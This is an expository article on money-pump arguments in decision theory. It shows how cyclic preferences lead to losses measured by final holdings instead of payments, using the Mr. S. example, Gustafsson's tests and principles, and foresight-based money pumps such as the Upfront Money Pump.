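# Money-pump arguments based on final holdings instead of lost money

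## Preferences, trades and the original money pump

In decision theory, the study of rational choice, a money-pump argument is meant to show that a certain pattern of preferences is irrational. It describes a series of trades that an agent with those preferences would accept and that would leave the agent worse off. In the best-known case, the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the agent starts with A, a trader can swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A, charging a little each time. The agent ends up with A again and less money. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) uses arguments of this kind to defend three of the four basic axioms of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational preference between uncertain prospects.

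In some versions of the money pump, the trader charges nothing, and the agent loses by ending up with an option it likes less than one it could have kept. These versions developed from the ones with payments and use the same terms.

### Kinds of preference

Decision theorists usually start from a single relation, in which an agent ranks X at least as high as Y. They use it to define three attitudes to a pair of options.

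| Attitude | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strict preference for X over Y | The agent ranks X at least as high as Y and does not rank Y at least as high as X. It then disprefers Y to X. | A tea drinker who takes coffee only when the tea has run out |
| Indifference | The agent ranks each at least as high as the other. | A shopper facing two identical tins of soup |
| Preferential gap | The agent ranks neither at least as high as the other. | Someone who cannot compare having an apple with having an orange |

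Indifference and a preferential gap are easy to confuse, because in both cases the agent might take either option. Making one option slightly worse can distinguish them. Gustafsson calls a version of an option that is worse in one respect the agent cares about, and otherwise the same, a souring, and he writes A− for a souring of A. A shopper who is indifferent between two tins will prefer the undamaged one if the other gets a dent. A preferential gap, however, can remain after such a change. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy (2016)* gives the example of a person comparing a career as a clarinettist with a career in law, who wants to rank neither at least as high as the other. Lowering the lawyer's salary by a hundred dollars a year would probably not help that person decide between them.

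Preferences are cyclic when strict preferences run in a circle. By the definition in the table, nobody can strictly prefer X to Y and also Y to X, so a circle needs at least three options. Gustafsson gives the example of a coffee drinker who likes sweet coffee but prefers less sugar when she cannot taste the difference. She cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but she can between one and three. Let A, B and C be the cups with one, two and three lumps. She prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

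Cyclic preferences can also come from a reasonable rule, such as preferring whatever the majority prefers. Suppose a third of a population ranks three options A, B, C from best to worst, another third ranks them B, C, A, and the last third ranks them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Someone who follows the majority therefore has cyclic preferences, even though no individual voter does.

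### Mr. S. and the department head

The first money pump appeared in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955), which set out to state purely formal conditions that any rational ranking must meet. One condition was that preference be transitive, meaning that whoever prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. Cyclic preferences violate transitivity, and the paper gave a case in which violating it looks reasonable.

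A cynical department head offers Mr. S. a choice of three posts: full professor at $5,000 (A), associate professor at $5,500 (B) or assistant professor at $6,000 (C). Mr. S. prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the higher rank is worth more to him than the extra $500. But he prefers C to A, because the $1,000 difference in salary outweighs the difference in rank. Davidson and colleagues grant that the reason behind each comparison may be a good one, but deny that the reasons could ever justify the whole set of preferences.

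Their argument for this begins without any trades. A ranking is supposed to guide choice, and they take the obvious principle to be that a rational choice "selects an alternative to which none is preferred". If several equivalent options rank highest, any of them is a rational choice. Mr. S. cannot follow this principle, because he prefers C to A, A to B, and B to C.

The authors introduce the bribes only at this point, in a story they say was inspired by Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. The department head, who has learned of Mr. S.'s preferences, notes that he prefers the associate professorship to the assistant professorship and offers it to him for a small payment. Mr. S. gives him $25. The head then points out that Mr. S. would like the full professorship even more, and collects another $25. As Mr. S. walks away satisfied, the head calls him back. He says he has just realised that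 Mr. S. would rather be an assistant professor than a full professor, and hints that he can arrange that too for another payment.

The story ends there, before the third price is named and the last trade is made. By this point there are already two separate grounds for complaint. Mr. S. is $50 poorer, and he holds A even though he prefers C, the post the bargaining began with.

Gustafsson doubts that the 1955 paper was meant to show Mr. S. paying for something he could have kept for free. He thinks it was meant to illustrate that Mr. S. would regret any choice he made from the three posts. Piper (2014), in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, disagrees with Gustafsson about much else but reads the bribes similarly, as putting a price on choices that would be irrational even without them. The order of the 1955 text favours this reading, since the principle comes first and the story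 follows as an example meant to make the point obvious.

Mr. S. might reply that he changed his mind between one offer and the next. Davidson and colleagues suggest treating preferences as dispositions that a person has over a period of time, with particular choices as evidence for them. If Mr. S. had revised his view of A and C after the first two choices, they would reconsider the verdict, because the charge of irrationality applies to someone who has all three preferences throughout.

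A few lines after the bribes, the paper describes another series of swaps, in which nobody pays. This passage defends a different condition, that equivalence in value be transitive. It describes a man who finds each option in a row equal in value to its neighbour, yet thinks the first better than the last. According to the paper, he will exchange the first for the last "in a series of equal swaps", which is inconsistent with his belief that the first is better. Piper quotes this remark as if it concerned Mr. S., but it concerns a chain of indifferences, and Mr. S. has none. The swaps are still an early example of trades that cost nothing at any step and leave the trader with something he ranks below what he had.

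### Tversky closes the circle

The label "money pump" came later. Gustafsson traces it to a 1965 paper by Edwards, Lindman and Phillips. By the end of that decade the argument had taken its now-familiar form, and the psychologist Amos Tversky could treat it as common knowledge. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) imagines a person who owns x and prefers y to x, z to y, and x to z. He argues that this person should be willing to pay to exchange x for y, pay again to exchange y for z, and pay a third time to exchange z for x. The person then owns x again but has less money.

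The third trade makes the loss easier to see. Finding fault with Mr. S.'s position after two swaps requires comparing two different posts according to his preferences. Tversky's trader ends with the option he started with, so only the money needs comparing, and anyone who prefers more money can agree that he has done badly. The argument assumes that he will pay. Gustafsson states this as a requirement of rationality: an agent who strictly prefers X to Y prefers it by some margin, so there is a souring of X, a version that may be only very slightly worse, that the agent still prefers to Y.

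Tversky mainly wanted to know whether people really have such preferences. He suspected that they come from a rule of thumb. An employer who cares most about intelligence, but knows that test scores are unreliable, might choose the more experienced applicant when the IQ gap is three points or less, and the higher-scoring one when it is larger. Small gaps can add up to a large one, so the employer's preferences can form a circle. Tversky noted that Mr. S. treats salary in much the same way, ignoring a difference of $500 but not one of $1,000.

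Tversky tested the idea with five gambles, ranging from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. The odds of neighbouring gambles differed so little that a person might ignore the difference and choose the larger prize. Of 18 Harvard undergraduates, eight leaned towards the circular pattern in a preliminary session, and Tversky brought those eight back for five weekly sessions. Six of them chose in circles, and for five of the six the departure from transitivity was statistically significant. Because Tversky selected participants who already leaned this way, the experiment shows that stable cyclic preferences exist and can be produced on purpose, but not how common they are. Most participants said afterwards that people are and should be transitive. Tversky called transitivity one of the most compelling principles of rational behaviour, but he doubted that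 his participants were necessarily irrational, given how much effort a shortcut can save.

The same paper contains an example that is closer to Mr. S.'s position after two swaps. A man plans to buy the simplest model of a compact car for $2,089. The salesman offers power steering, which brings the price to $2,167, and the difference seems negligible to him. A good radio for $47 and power brakes for $64 also seem worth adding. He continues until he has a car with every accessory for $2,593. He may then prefer the simplest car, because he is not willing to spend $504 on all the extras together. The price is part of each option he compares, and nobody charges him a separate fee for swapping. The problem is that he ends up with a car he likes less than the first one at its original price.

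### Describing a series of offers

Arguments about such cases depend on what each person could have done, and decision theorists track these options with a decision tree, a branching diagram of the choices an agent may face in order. The department head's first two offers form a small tree. At the first choice point, Mr. S. can keep C or pay $25 for B. If he pays, he reaches a second choice point, where he can keep B or pay $25 for A.

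A plan specifies what to choose at every choice point the agent can reach by following it. Mr. S. has three plans: refuse at once, accept and then refuse, or accept twice. The first plan doesn't cover the second offer, because Mr. S. never receives it if he refuses at once. An agent's final holding is the option it has when the offers end. Leaving the bribes aside, the three plans lead to the final holdings C, B and A, respectively.

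Which plan Mr. S. carries out depends on how he thinks about the future. Myopic choice means treating each offer as if it were the last. Mr. S. chooses myopically when he pays for B because he prefers it to C, without asking what the department head might propose next. Backward induction means predicting one's later choices, starting from the last, and choosing now in light of them. If Mr. S. knew that both offers were coming, he could foresee that he would give up B for A, conclude that paying the first $25 would lead him to A, and keep C, which he prefers to A. Foresight can therefore change where a series of trades ends. Gustafsson insists that a money pump is convincing only if the agent knows the whole series of offers in advance. Losing to a trader who knows more than you do need not be a sign of irrationality. Neither Mr. S. nor Tversky's trader is told in advance which offers are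 coming.

### Taking the money out

In Gustafsson's retelling of the 1955 story, a dean takes $20 from his victim three times and leaves him with the full professorship he started with. Gustafsson adds that the payment need not be in money. Money has no special connection with rationality, and a person who does not prefer having more of it does nothing irrational by losing some. The victim does badly because he ends with A−, the professorship less $60, when he could have kept A, which he prefers. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, likewise treats the threat of being fleeced as a dramatic sign of a defect that the preferences would have even without the threat.

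If the payments only add drama, the argument should work without them. Suppose the department head lets Mr. S. exchange C for B, and then B for A, at no charge, and then allows no more exchanges. Mr. S. took the post he preferred each time, so each choice, considered alone, satisfies the principle that Davidson and colleagues laid down. Yet he ends up with A, and he still prefers C. The objection in this reformulated argument is that the agent ends up with an option it strictly disprefers to one it could have kept.

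## What counts as a loss when no money changes hands

Mr. S. held the assistant professorship before the free exchanges began, and he could have kept it by refusing once. Someone else might refuse the first offer in a series and miss something better, which she never held, that only the second offer would have brought. Or, as in the original money pump, someone might end with what she started with, minus a payment. All three end with something worse than they could have had, but that description doesn't specify what exactly the loss is. Three tests distinguish the cases.

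- An agent fails the wide test if it prefers the outcome of some other plan open at the start to its final holding.
- An agent fails the narrow test if it prefers something it actually held, and could have kept, to its final holding.
- An agent fails the souring test if its final holding is a dispreferred souring of what it would have had by refusing every offer.

An agent that fails the souring test also fails the narrow test, because it could have kept what it started with by refusing every offer. An agent that fails the narrow test also fails the wide test, because keeping what it started with was one of the plans open to it at the start. But an agent can fail the wide test without failing the narrow test, and can fail the narrow test without failing the souring test.

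All three tests require a strict preference for the other option, so a musician who ends up in law does not fail any of them merely by being unable to rank law against playing the clarinet. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, Gustafsson argues that the money-pump argument for transitivity fails if rational preferences may contain such gaps in ranking.

### Five endings for Mr. S.

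Suppose Mr. S. starts as full professor (A) instead of assistant professor (C). As before, he prefers A to associate professor (B), B to C, and C to A. The department head offers him C in exchange for A, then B for C, then A for B, and stops as soon as Mr. S. refuses an offer. The last exchange may be free, or it may carry a small fee that turns A into A−.

| Swaps accepted | Final holding | Wide test | Narrow test | Souring test |
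|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | Fails: he prefers C, which was open to him | Passes | Passes |
| One | C | Fails: he prefers B, which was open to him | Passes | Passes |
| Two | B | Fails: he prefers A, which was open to him | Fails: he held A | Passes |
| Three, all free | A | Fails: he prefers C, which was open to him | Fails: he held C | Passes |
| Three, with a fee on the last | A− | Fails: he prefers A, which was open to him | Fails: he held A | Fails: A− is a souring of A |

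After two swaps, Mr. S. has a post he likes less than the one he started with. He still passes the souring test, because the associate professorship has a lower rank than the full professorship but pays $500 more, so it is not simply a worse version of the same post.

In the table's free round trip, Mr. S. ends with A, the post he started with, at the same salary. He still fails the narrow test because he held C along the way and prefers it to A. If he had refused the first offer, he would also have ended with A, but he would have passed. The narrow test therefore depends on what he held along the way as well as what he ends with, while the other two tests treat the two cases alike.

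Returning to the starting point can be a loss even when staying there is not, because a man who took C and then traded it away gave up an improvement, whereas a man who never took C only passed one up. That is a real difference, though a smaller one than losing money. Some definitions of a money pump are loose enough to include the free round trip. *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson, 2026) describes agents subject to money pumps as giving up "for no gain, what they could have kept for free". Read literally, that description fits Mr. S., who could have kept C for free but ends with something he ranks below it.

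### Comparing whole plans

Davidson and colleagues held that a rational choice selects an option to which no other is preferred. Gustafsson calls a rule of this kind the Maximization Rule. It permits an agent to choose a prospect if and only if the agent prefers no other feasible prospect to it. A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities, so a post that Mr. S. is certain to get is a prospect with one outcome. If the department head offered Mr. S. all three contracts at once and asked him to sign one, the rule would forbid him to sign any of them. The wide test applies the same idea to plans, so if the department head instead offers the posts in a series, Mr. S. fails the test wherever he stops.

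The single choice is often called synchronic and the series diachronic. Levy points out that the synchronic argument depends on the assumption that preferences between pairs carry over to a choice from all three options. Anyone who treats a failure of the wide test as a fault needs much the same assumption, because Mr. S. has several endings open to him at the start and the test compares them only two at a time.

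The wide test can still detect losses that the other two miss. *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* describes someone who chooses between coffee and tea, which she cannot rank, and who may then trade her drink for a slightly worse version of the other one. Suppose she picks the coffee and trades it for the worse tea. She could have picked the better tea and kept it. But she never held the better tea, and she does not prefer the coffee to the worse tea, so she passes the narrow test. She also passes the souring test, since refusing the trade would have left her with coffee. Most people would still say she had mismanaged her choices.

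To explain that reaction, the paper formulates a Comparative Money Pump Principle. Under this principle, when there is no risk, a sequence of choices whose outcome one knows in advance to be worse than that of another available sequence is less rational than a sequence of which one does not know this. The principle is close to the wide test, but it concerns worse outcomes rather than dispreferred ones and applies only to people who know what is coming. It also only ranks sequences against each other, so it gives no ranking if every ending is worse than some other, as would be the case for Mr. S. if his preferences determined what is worse. The paper eventually rejects the principle because it conflicts with two others. The first is that one sequence can be more rational than another only if some difference in the rationality of their individual choices favours it. The second is that, in a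 single choice where only the value of the options matters, one option can be more rational than another only if some comparison between the currently available options favours it.

Whether an agent fails the wide test also depends on which plans count as available. Gustafsson counts a plan as available if the agent can intentionally follow it. He considers the objection that this is too broad, because an agent may be unable to make its future self carry out the plan. Suppose Mr. S. stops after one swap, with C. He fails the wide test because he prefers B to C. But to end with B he would have had to refuse the third offer, and he would not have refused it, since he prefers A to B. If the only available plans are those he could ensure at the start that he would carry out, then B was never available to him and he passes. Discussing a related case, Gustafsson replies that the agent cannot ensure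 this precisely because its preferences are circular.

This dispute affects the narrow test less. In the department head's series, Mr. S. could have kept whatever he held by refusing once, on the spot, without relying on his later self.

### Two meanings of dominance

Gustafsson sometimes calls a plan "dominated" when the agent would prefer the outcome of another available plan. Following a dominated plan in this sense is the same as failing the wide test. Decision theorists also use "dominated" when comparing gambles, and the two uses are easy to confuse.

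A state of the world specifies everything the agent is uncertain about except its own choices. One gamble dominates another if the agent prefers the first gamble's outcome in every state. For example, a ticket that pays $100 if it rains tomorrow and $20 if it stays dry dominates one that pays $90 and $10 in the same states. Someone choosing between the tickets does not need to know the chance of rain and has not yet traded anything.

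Gustafsson describes a pair of gambles for which this second kind of dominance gives a surprising result. The agent has the same circular preferences as Mr. S. and keeps them even when the preferred option is soured twice, so it prefers a twice-soured C to A, a twice-soured A to B, and a twice-soured B to C. There are three equally likely states.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
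| First gamble | A | B | C |
| Second gamble | C−− | A−− | B−− |

In every state the agent prefers what the second gamble yields, so dominance across states favours the second gamble. But the second gamble offers the same three things as the first with the same probabilities, and each is two sourings worse, so another of Gustafsson's principles requires the agent to prefer the first. An agent that obeyed both principles would have to prefer each gamble to the other, which is impossible by the definition of strict preference. This is a separate argument against circular preferences, and it involves no series of offers or final holding.

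The two meanings can also occur together. Elga and Gustafsson describe a dominated sequence of choices as one that yields a worse outcome "come what may" than a competing sequence. Like the wide test, that definition compares plans, but it does so state by state. When nothing is uncertain, there is only one state, so the definition is equivalent to the wide test, provided that "worse" means "less preferred".

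In *A Deluxe Money Pump*, Dougherty (2014) uses dominance for another purpose. Dougherty changes the money pump so that dominance reasoning applies to it, in order to block the response that an agent with foresight would refuse to trade. An earlier argument of Gustafsson's also uses dominance, to handle preferences that violate transitivity without forming a circle. The classic money pump does not cover these preferences, as Mongin (2012) explains in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*. Gustafsson replaced the three options in such cases with three lotteries and applied a dominance principle to the lotteries. In both arguments, dominance is a premise about what the agent should prefer or choose along the way, whereas the wide test concerns where the agent ends up.

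### Walking away from every offer

The souring test corresponds to what Gustafsson calls the Principle of Unexploitability, which he describes as the main assumption of money-pump arguments. Suppose exactly one of an agent's plans amounts to refusing all of an exploiter's offers, and that plan leads to X. Another available plan leads to X−, a souring of X that the agent likes less than X. According to the principle, a rational agent that knows what decision problem it faces does not follow the second plan. The principle covers the loss of anything the agent cares about, not only money.

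Violating the principle takes a little more than failing the souring test. In the last line of the table, Mr. S. fails the test whether or not he knew about the later offers, but he violates the principle only if he knew the whole series of offers from the beginning. None of the free endings violates the principle.

The clause about walking away sets the baseline for measuring a loss. Gustafsson discusses a set-up with three branches in which an agent with circular preferences always ends with A−, B− or C−, although different choices would have led to the same thing unsoured. The agent therefore always fails the wide test. But suppose it started with A and ended with C−. It prefers C− to A, so it has done better than if it had walked away, and it has not paid for anything it already had. The exploiter had to give up C to collect the fee, so it may not have gained from the exchange.

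Gustafsson anticipates the objection that the exploiter's profit should be irrelevant, since ending with X− when one could have had X is bad enough. He answers with an infinite series of offers. Each offer adds some money to what the agent has, and the agent may stop at any point and keep the total. But if it accepts every offer, it must give all the money back and pay a little extra. Wherever the agent stops, it would have preferred to stop one offer later. Every plan therefore fails the wide test, even though the only preference involved is for more money over less. The same can happen in a single choice from infinitely many options, each less preferred than some other. Gustafsson concludes that being exploited can be a sign of irrationality, but missing out on a sure benefit cannot.

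This is a strong objection to treating every failure of the wide test as irrational, but it does not apply to the narrow test. An agent that stops after ten offers has the best thing it ever held, so it passes the narrow test. In any series of swaps, an agent that refuses every offer also passes, because it has only ever held one thing. At least one plan therefore always passes the narrow test, whereas every plan fails the wide test in the infinite series. Gustafsson's argument gives a reason to look for something stricter than the wide test, but it does not show that the loss must be a souring.

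Gustafsson drops the walking-away clause in another principle, the Irrationality of Single Sourings. It covers cases where the agent first chooses between taking X and going on, and, if it goes on, chooses between X− and some other option Y. If the agent prefers X to X− and knows all this in advance, the sequence of going on and then taking X− is irrational, even if walking away would have led to Y.

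Suppose Mr. S. is an associate professor, and the department head offers him the full professorship today. If he puts off his answer, he can choose tomorrow between the same professorship at $50 less and the post he already has. He waits and takes the professorship at $50 less, which he still prefers to his old post. He is better off than when he started, so he passes the narrow and souring tests and does not violate the Principle of Unexploitability. But he fails the wide test, and his choices are irrational according to the Irrationality of Single Sourings. Gustafsson uses this second principle in his argument against preferential gaps. It covers only two choices of a particular form, so it avoids the problem with infinite series. But because Gustafsson relies on it, his case for the axioms does not rest on exploitation alone.

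### Leaving room for a fee

Mr. S. reaches the last line of the table only if he is willing to pay for the third swap. He might prefer A to B but still prefer keeping B to having A and even one cent less. He would then keep B, and the exploiter would get nothing from him.

Gustafsson excludes this with a requirement that Tversky's example of the paying trader also relied on, which he calls Unidimensional Continuity of Preference. It says that whenever an agent prefers X to Y, there is some souring of X that the agent likes less than X but still prefers to Y. This differs from the Continuity axiom of expected utility theory, which concerns changes in probability.

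The requirement is plausible for money and salaries, which come in small units compared with most of the things people care about. It seems less plausible for someone who cares only about things that come in steps. Suppose a person cares only about pleasure and can't notice differences in it below a certain size. If A gives her more pleasure than B by just the smallest difference she can notice, the mildest souring she could notice would make A only as good as B. No souring of A would then be worse than A but still better than B, so she has no reason to trade B for a soured A.

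Gustafsson responds to this worry with a probabilistic version of the argument. Instead of A−, the exploiter offers a lottery that gives the agent A with, say, a 99 per cent chance and A− with a 1 per cent chance. She can prefer this lottery to B even though she does not prefer A− to B. The exploiter now gains only some of the time, but still risks nothing. Gustafsson also considers whether it is strange for a requirement of rationality to imply that a suitable souring exists, and replies that the souring need only be possible, not actual.

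The free version needs none of this. A myopic agent will trade A for C, C for B and B for A as long as it prefers each new option to the last, however slightly. The person who counts pleasure in steps completes the cycle as readily as Mr. S. But without a fee she never reaches A−, the only ending in the table that fails the souring test, so any objection to her has to rest on the narrow test or the wide one.

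## Free swaps when preferences run in a circle

An agent that chooses myopically will accept free swaps around a circle one after another. Looking ahead sometimes helps an agent avoid a bad ending and sometimes leads it to one, depending on what happens after it refuses a swap. Two short series of offers, each with two free swaps, show the difference.

In both series, Mr. S. starts as a full professor (A). As before, he prefers A to associate professor (B), B to assistant professor (C), and C to A, but now he knows from the start which offers the department head will make.

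### When a refusal ends the offers

In the first series, the department head offers C in exchange for A. If Mr. S. accepts, the head offers B in exchange for C. If Mr. S. refuses either offer, the bargaining ends and he keeps what he has.

If Mr. S. chooses myopically, he fails the narrow test, because he makes both swaps and ends with B although he prefers A and could have kept it.

If he uses backward induction, he foresees that he would give up C for B. His choice at the start is therefore between A and B, so he refuses the first offer and keeps A. He passes the narrow test but fails the wide test without making a trade, because he prefers C to A and could have had C by accepting the first offer and refusing the second.

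This way of escaping a money pump is called the foresight objection. In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), Rabinowicz traces it to Frederic Schick, who wrote in 1986 that a person who sees what is coming "need not act as if he wore blinders". Edward McClennen later restated it in terms of backward induction, and Rabinowicz defended it in 1995.

The objection works against the standard money pump, in which the department head makes a third offer of A for B at a small fee. Mr. S. would accept that offer and end with A−, so at the second offer he compares C with A− and keeps C. Knowing this, he accepts the first offer. The third offer helps him by giving him a reason to stop at C, which he prefers to the post he started with. He would also stop at C, after one trade, if the third swap were free.

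Rabinowicz proves that in any series of this kind, if every refusal ends the offers, an agent that uses backward induction never ends with something it likes less than what it started with. The agent correctly predicts where accepting the first offer will lead, and it would refuse if it preferred its starting option to that outcome. The same reasoning applies to each later offer it accepts, so it also never ends with something it likes less than an option it held along the way, and it always passes the narrow test.

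### When a refusal leads to another offer

In the second series, the department head offers the same two posts in the opposite order, and now an acceptance ends the bargaining. He first offers B in exchange for A. If Mr. S. refuses, the head makes a final offer of C in exchange for A.

Mr. S. again reasons backward from the last offer. He would take C, since he prefers it to A. Refusing B would therefore lead to C, and he prefers B to C, so he accepts B. He ends as an associate professor, although he prefers the full professorship and would still have it if he had refused both offers. He has paid nothing, and B is not a souring of A. He fails the narrow and wide tests and passes the souring test.

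In the standard money pump, the agent prefers each new option to the one it gives up. Here Mr. S. makes a single swap, which he would have refused if it had been the only offer. He accepts a post he likes less than his current one, A, because he expects that he would otherwise exchange A for C. Yet he prefers C to A, so he is avoiding an exchange that would have been an improvement.

A myopic agent does better in this series. It refuses B because it prefers A, then takes C, which it prefers to A. It passes the narrow test but fails the wide test because it could have had B.

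Gustafsson also considers naive choice, which lies between these two approaches. A naive agent looks at the outcomes of all its plans and starts towards one that seems acceptable, without considering whether it will later change course. With circular preferences, it has no favourite among A, B and C, so it might aim for any of them. The table shows the outcome of each approach.

| Way of choosing | First series (C, then B) | Second series (B, then C) |
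|---|---|---|
| Myopic choice | Ends with B and fails the narrow test | Ends with C and passes |
| Backward induction | Keeps A and passes | Ends with B and fails the narrow test |
| Naive choice, aiming at A | Keeps A and passes | Ends with C and passes |
| Naive choice, aiming at B | Ends with B and fails the narrow test | Ends with B and fails the narrow test |
| Naive choice, aiming at C | Ends with B and fails the narrow test | Ends with C and passes |

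Neither myopic choice nor backward induction passes the narrow test in both series. A naive agent can pass in both, but only if it happens to aim at A in the first series and at A or C in the second. As before, the agent fails the wide test whichever option it ends up with.

### The Upfront Money Pump

The second series is a shortened version of the Upfront Money Pump, which Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, designed to work against agents that use backward induction. The full version has one more offer at the beginning. The agent starts with A, and the exploiter makes up to three offers:

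1. A− in exchange for A, which amounts to an invitation to give money away.
2. If the agent refuses, B in exchange for A.
3. If the agent refuses again, C in exchange for A.

Accepting any offer ends the series. The agent prefers A to A−, A− to B, B to C, and C to both A and A−. At the third offer it would take C. At the second it would take B, because refusing would lead to C. At the first, refusing would lead to B, so it pays and ends with A−, although it could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers. It fails the souring test as well as the other two.

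The paid version begins by offering the agent a chance to end the bargaining and keep A for a fee. Removing that whole offer leaves the free version. If only the fee were removed, the agent would accept the offer, since refusing would lead to B, and it would pass the narrow test. The free version works only because the agent has no chance to end the bargaining and keep A.

Both versions extend to longer circles. Suppose an agent prefers the first option to the second, the second to the third, and so on, but prefers the last to the first. It starts with the first option, and the exploiter offers the others in order. By the same reasoning, the agent accepts the second option at once, although it prefers the first. In the paid version, the exploiter begins by offering the first option for a small fee, and the agent pays to keep what it already has.

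The paid version can also produce much larger losses. Suppose an agent prefers one option to the next even when it costs a cent more, however high both prices are. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe a series of offers that ends with C for one cent. The offer before that is B for two cents, the one before that is A for three cents, and so on back to a first offer of A for $1,000,000.02. Backward induction leads the agent to pay this to keep what it already has. Free offers cannot build up such a loss, because the agent ends with A, B or C however many offers it gets.

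### Whether Mr. S. could have kept A

In the first series, a single refusal guarantees that Mr. S. keeps A. In the second, he must refuse twice to keep it, and he predicts that he would not refuse the second time. So it is less obvious that he could have kept A, and the narrow test depends on whether he could have.

Isaac Levi (not the Levy quoted earlier) raised this objection to an earlier money pump. Rabinowicz (2014) reports Levi's view in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*. At the start, Levi holds, the agent can only predict its later choices and does not control them, so there is no single moment at which it can choose to refuse every offer. Levi accepts that circular preferences can be costly, but he compares the cost to a tax, and being liable to a tax is not irrational.

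Rabinowicz responds by changing the case slightly. In his version, the agent could settle the whole series of choices at the start and would then carry them out, but instead decides on each offer as it comes. Refusing every offer is an available option that the agent never considers. Levi replies that ignoring an available option is itself irrational, so the agent's mistake is deciding piecemeal. Rabinowicz doubts that people must always consider every option, since planning far ahead can be difficult and take a lot of time and effort. He concludes only that someone who wants to decide one thing at a time had better not have circular preferences.

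This exchange concerned a money pump with payments. An agent who decided on everything at once would see that refusing every offer leads to the same option as accepting them all, without the payments. Deciding this way helps Mr. S. less in the free series. If he considers all his plans together, he has to choose from A, B and C, and for each of them there is another he prefers.

### How much trust backward induction requires

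Backward induction depends on predictions about choices that the agent may never face. The standard objection is that some of these choices could arise only after the agent had already done something irrational, and it is unclear why the agent should expect to choose rationally from then on. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz add that irrational choices might become a bad habit.

Rabinowicz's first answer to the foresight objection, which he found in 1997, is open to this criticism. It is a money pump in which the exploiter repeats any offer that the agent refuses. A simplified version has three rounds, and the agent starts with A. The exploiter offers C for A, then B for C, then A− for B. In the last round the agent accepts whatever swap is on offer, because it prefers the new option and no more offers will follow. In the second round it therefore expects to make one more swap whatever it does, so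 accepting moves its final holding one step further around the circle, to something it prefers. The same reasoning applies in the first round, so the agent accepts all three offers and ends with A−.

Gustafsson shows how a little self-doubt can block this reasoning. Suppose the agent expects to choose badly and end with C if it accepts the first offer, but to choose well and end with B if it refuses. Since it prefers B to C, it should refuse. Accepting would be irrational, so the agent predicts bad choices only after an irrational one. Ruling out these predictions would require assuming that a rational agent still trusts itself after it has acted irrationally.

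The Upfront Money Pump does not need that assumption, because it is what Rabinowicz, in *Grappling With the Centipede* (1998), calls a BI-terminating decision problem, one in which any choice made by backward induction ends the series. In the second free series, for example, an agent using backward induction would accept at both points, and accepting at either one ends the bargaining. The first free series is also BI-terminating, since the agent would refuse at the start, which ends it.

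For such problems it is enough to assume that the agent remains rational, and trusts itself to do so, at the choice points it can reach without acting irrationally. In the second free series, the argument is a short proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that it is rational for Mr. S. to refuse B.
2. He can then reach the second offer without having acted irrationally, so he would choose rationally there, and he expects this at the start.
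3. He would therefore take C, which he prefers to A.
4. Refusing B therefore leads to C. But he prefers B to C, so refusing B is not rational after all.

The proof does not cover what Mr. S. would do after an irrational refusal. The Upfront Money Pump requires one more step of the same kind to show that refusing to pay at the start would also be irrational.

One might object that accepting could be irrational too, leaving Mr. S. with no rational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz consider this objection to the paid version and reply that accepting is rational if the agent expects to do worse by refusing, as the agent may well expect. Mr. S. can give the same reply, because if he expects to take C next, he has a good reason to take B now.

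The proof relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that what is rational at a choice point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. When the head offers C, Mr. S. compares it with A and ignores that he has just turned down B. Resolute choice would let him stick to a plan to refuse both offers.

Elga and Gustafsson use the same limited assumption about trust in a case that involves uncertainty. Their agent prefers X to Y but knows that it would prefer Y once it learned whether a certain proposition was true, whatever the answer. It holds a slightly worse version of X and expects to exchange it for Y after learning the answer. So at the start it accepts an even worse version of X to avoid learning the answer. As in the Upfront Money Pump, the agent gives something up to avoid a choice that it expects to make later.

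Dougherty's money pump avoids backward induction. As Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe it, the agent owns one unit each of A, B and C, and its preference between extra units does not depend on what else it owns. The exploiter offers to replace a unit of A with one of C, then a unit of C with one of B, and finally a unit of B with one of A for a small fee. The agent receives every offer regardless of its earlier answers, and it prefers to accept each one whatever it does about the others. If it accepts all three, it ends up with the same collection it started with, minus the fee.

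The first two swaps alone would produce a loss without any payment. They leave the agent with two units of B and one of C, which it likes less than its original collection because it prefers A to B. But this method applies only to goods that come in units. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also object that an early choice might affect how rationally the agent makes later ones, in which case the agent cannot treat the offers as independent.

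### Choosing from the whole circle

These arguments show that foresight does not always prevent Mr. S. from ending up with B. Someone who sees nothing wrong with circular preferences may still ask why ending up with B is bad. The Maximization Rule cannot explain why, because it forbids choosing any of the three posts. Anyone who accepts circular preferences needs a more lenient rule for choosing among options ranked in a circle.

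Gustafsson discusses a rule of this kind, the Uncovered-Choice Rule. It excludes an option X only if there is another available option Y such that:

- the agent prefers Y to X, and
- the agent also prefers Y to every available option to which it prefers X.

The rule therefore requires both that the agent prefers Y to X and that Y beats everything that X beats. The table applies the rule to a choice from A, A−, B and C.

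| Option | He prefers it to | He prefers to it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A− and B | C | Allowed, because he does not prefer C to B |
| A− | B | A and C | Excluded, because he prefers A to both A− and B |
| B | C | A and A− | Allowed, because he prefers neither A nor A− to C |
| C | A and A− | B | Allowed, because he does not prefer B to A |

The table assumes that he prefers C to A−, which is plausible because he already prefers C to A. The rule excludes only A−. If A− is unavailable, the rule excludes nothing, because each remaining option beats one other and loses to one other, and no option beats both another option and the one which that option beats.

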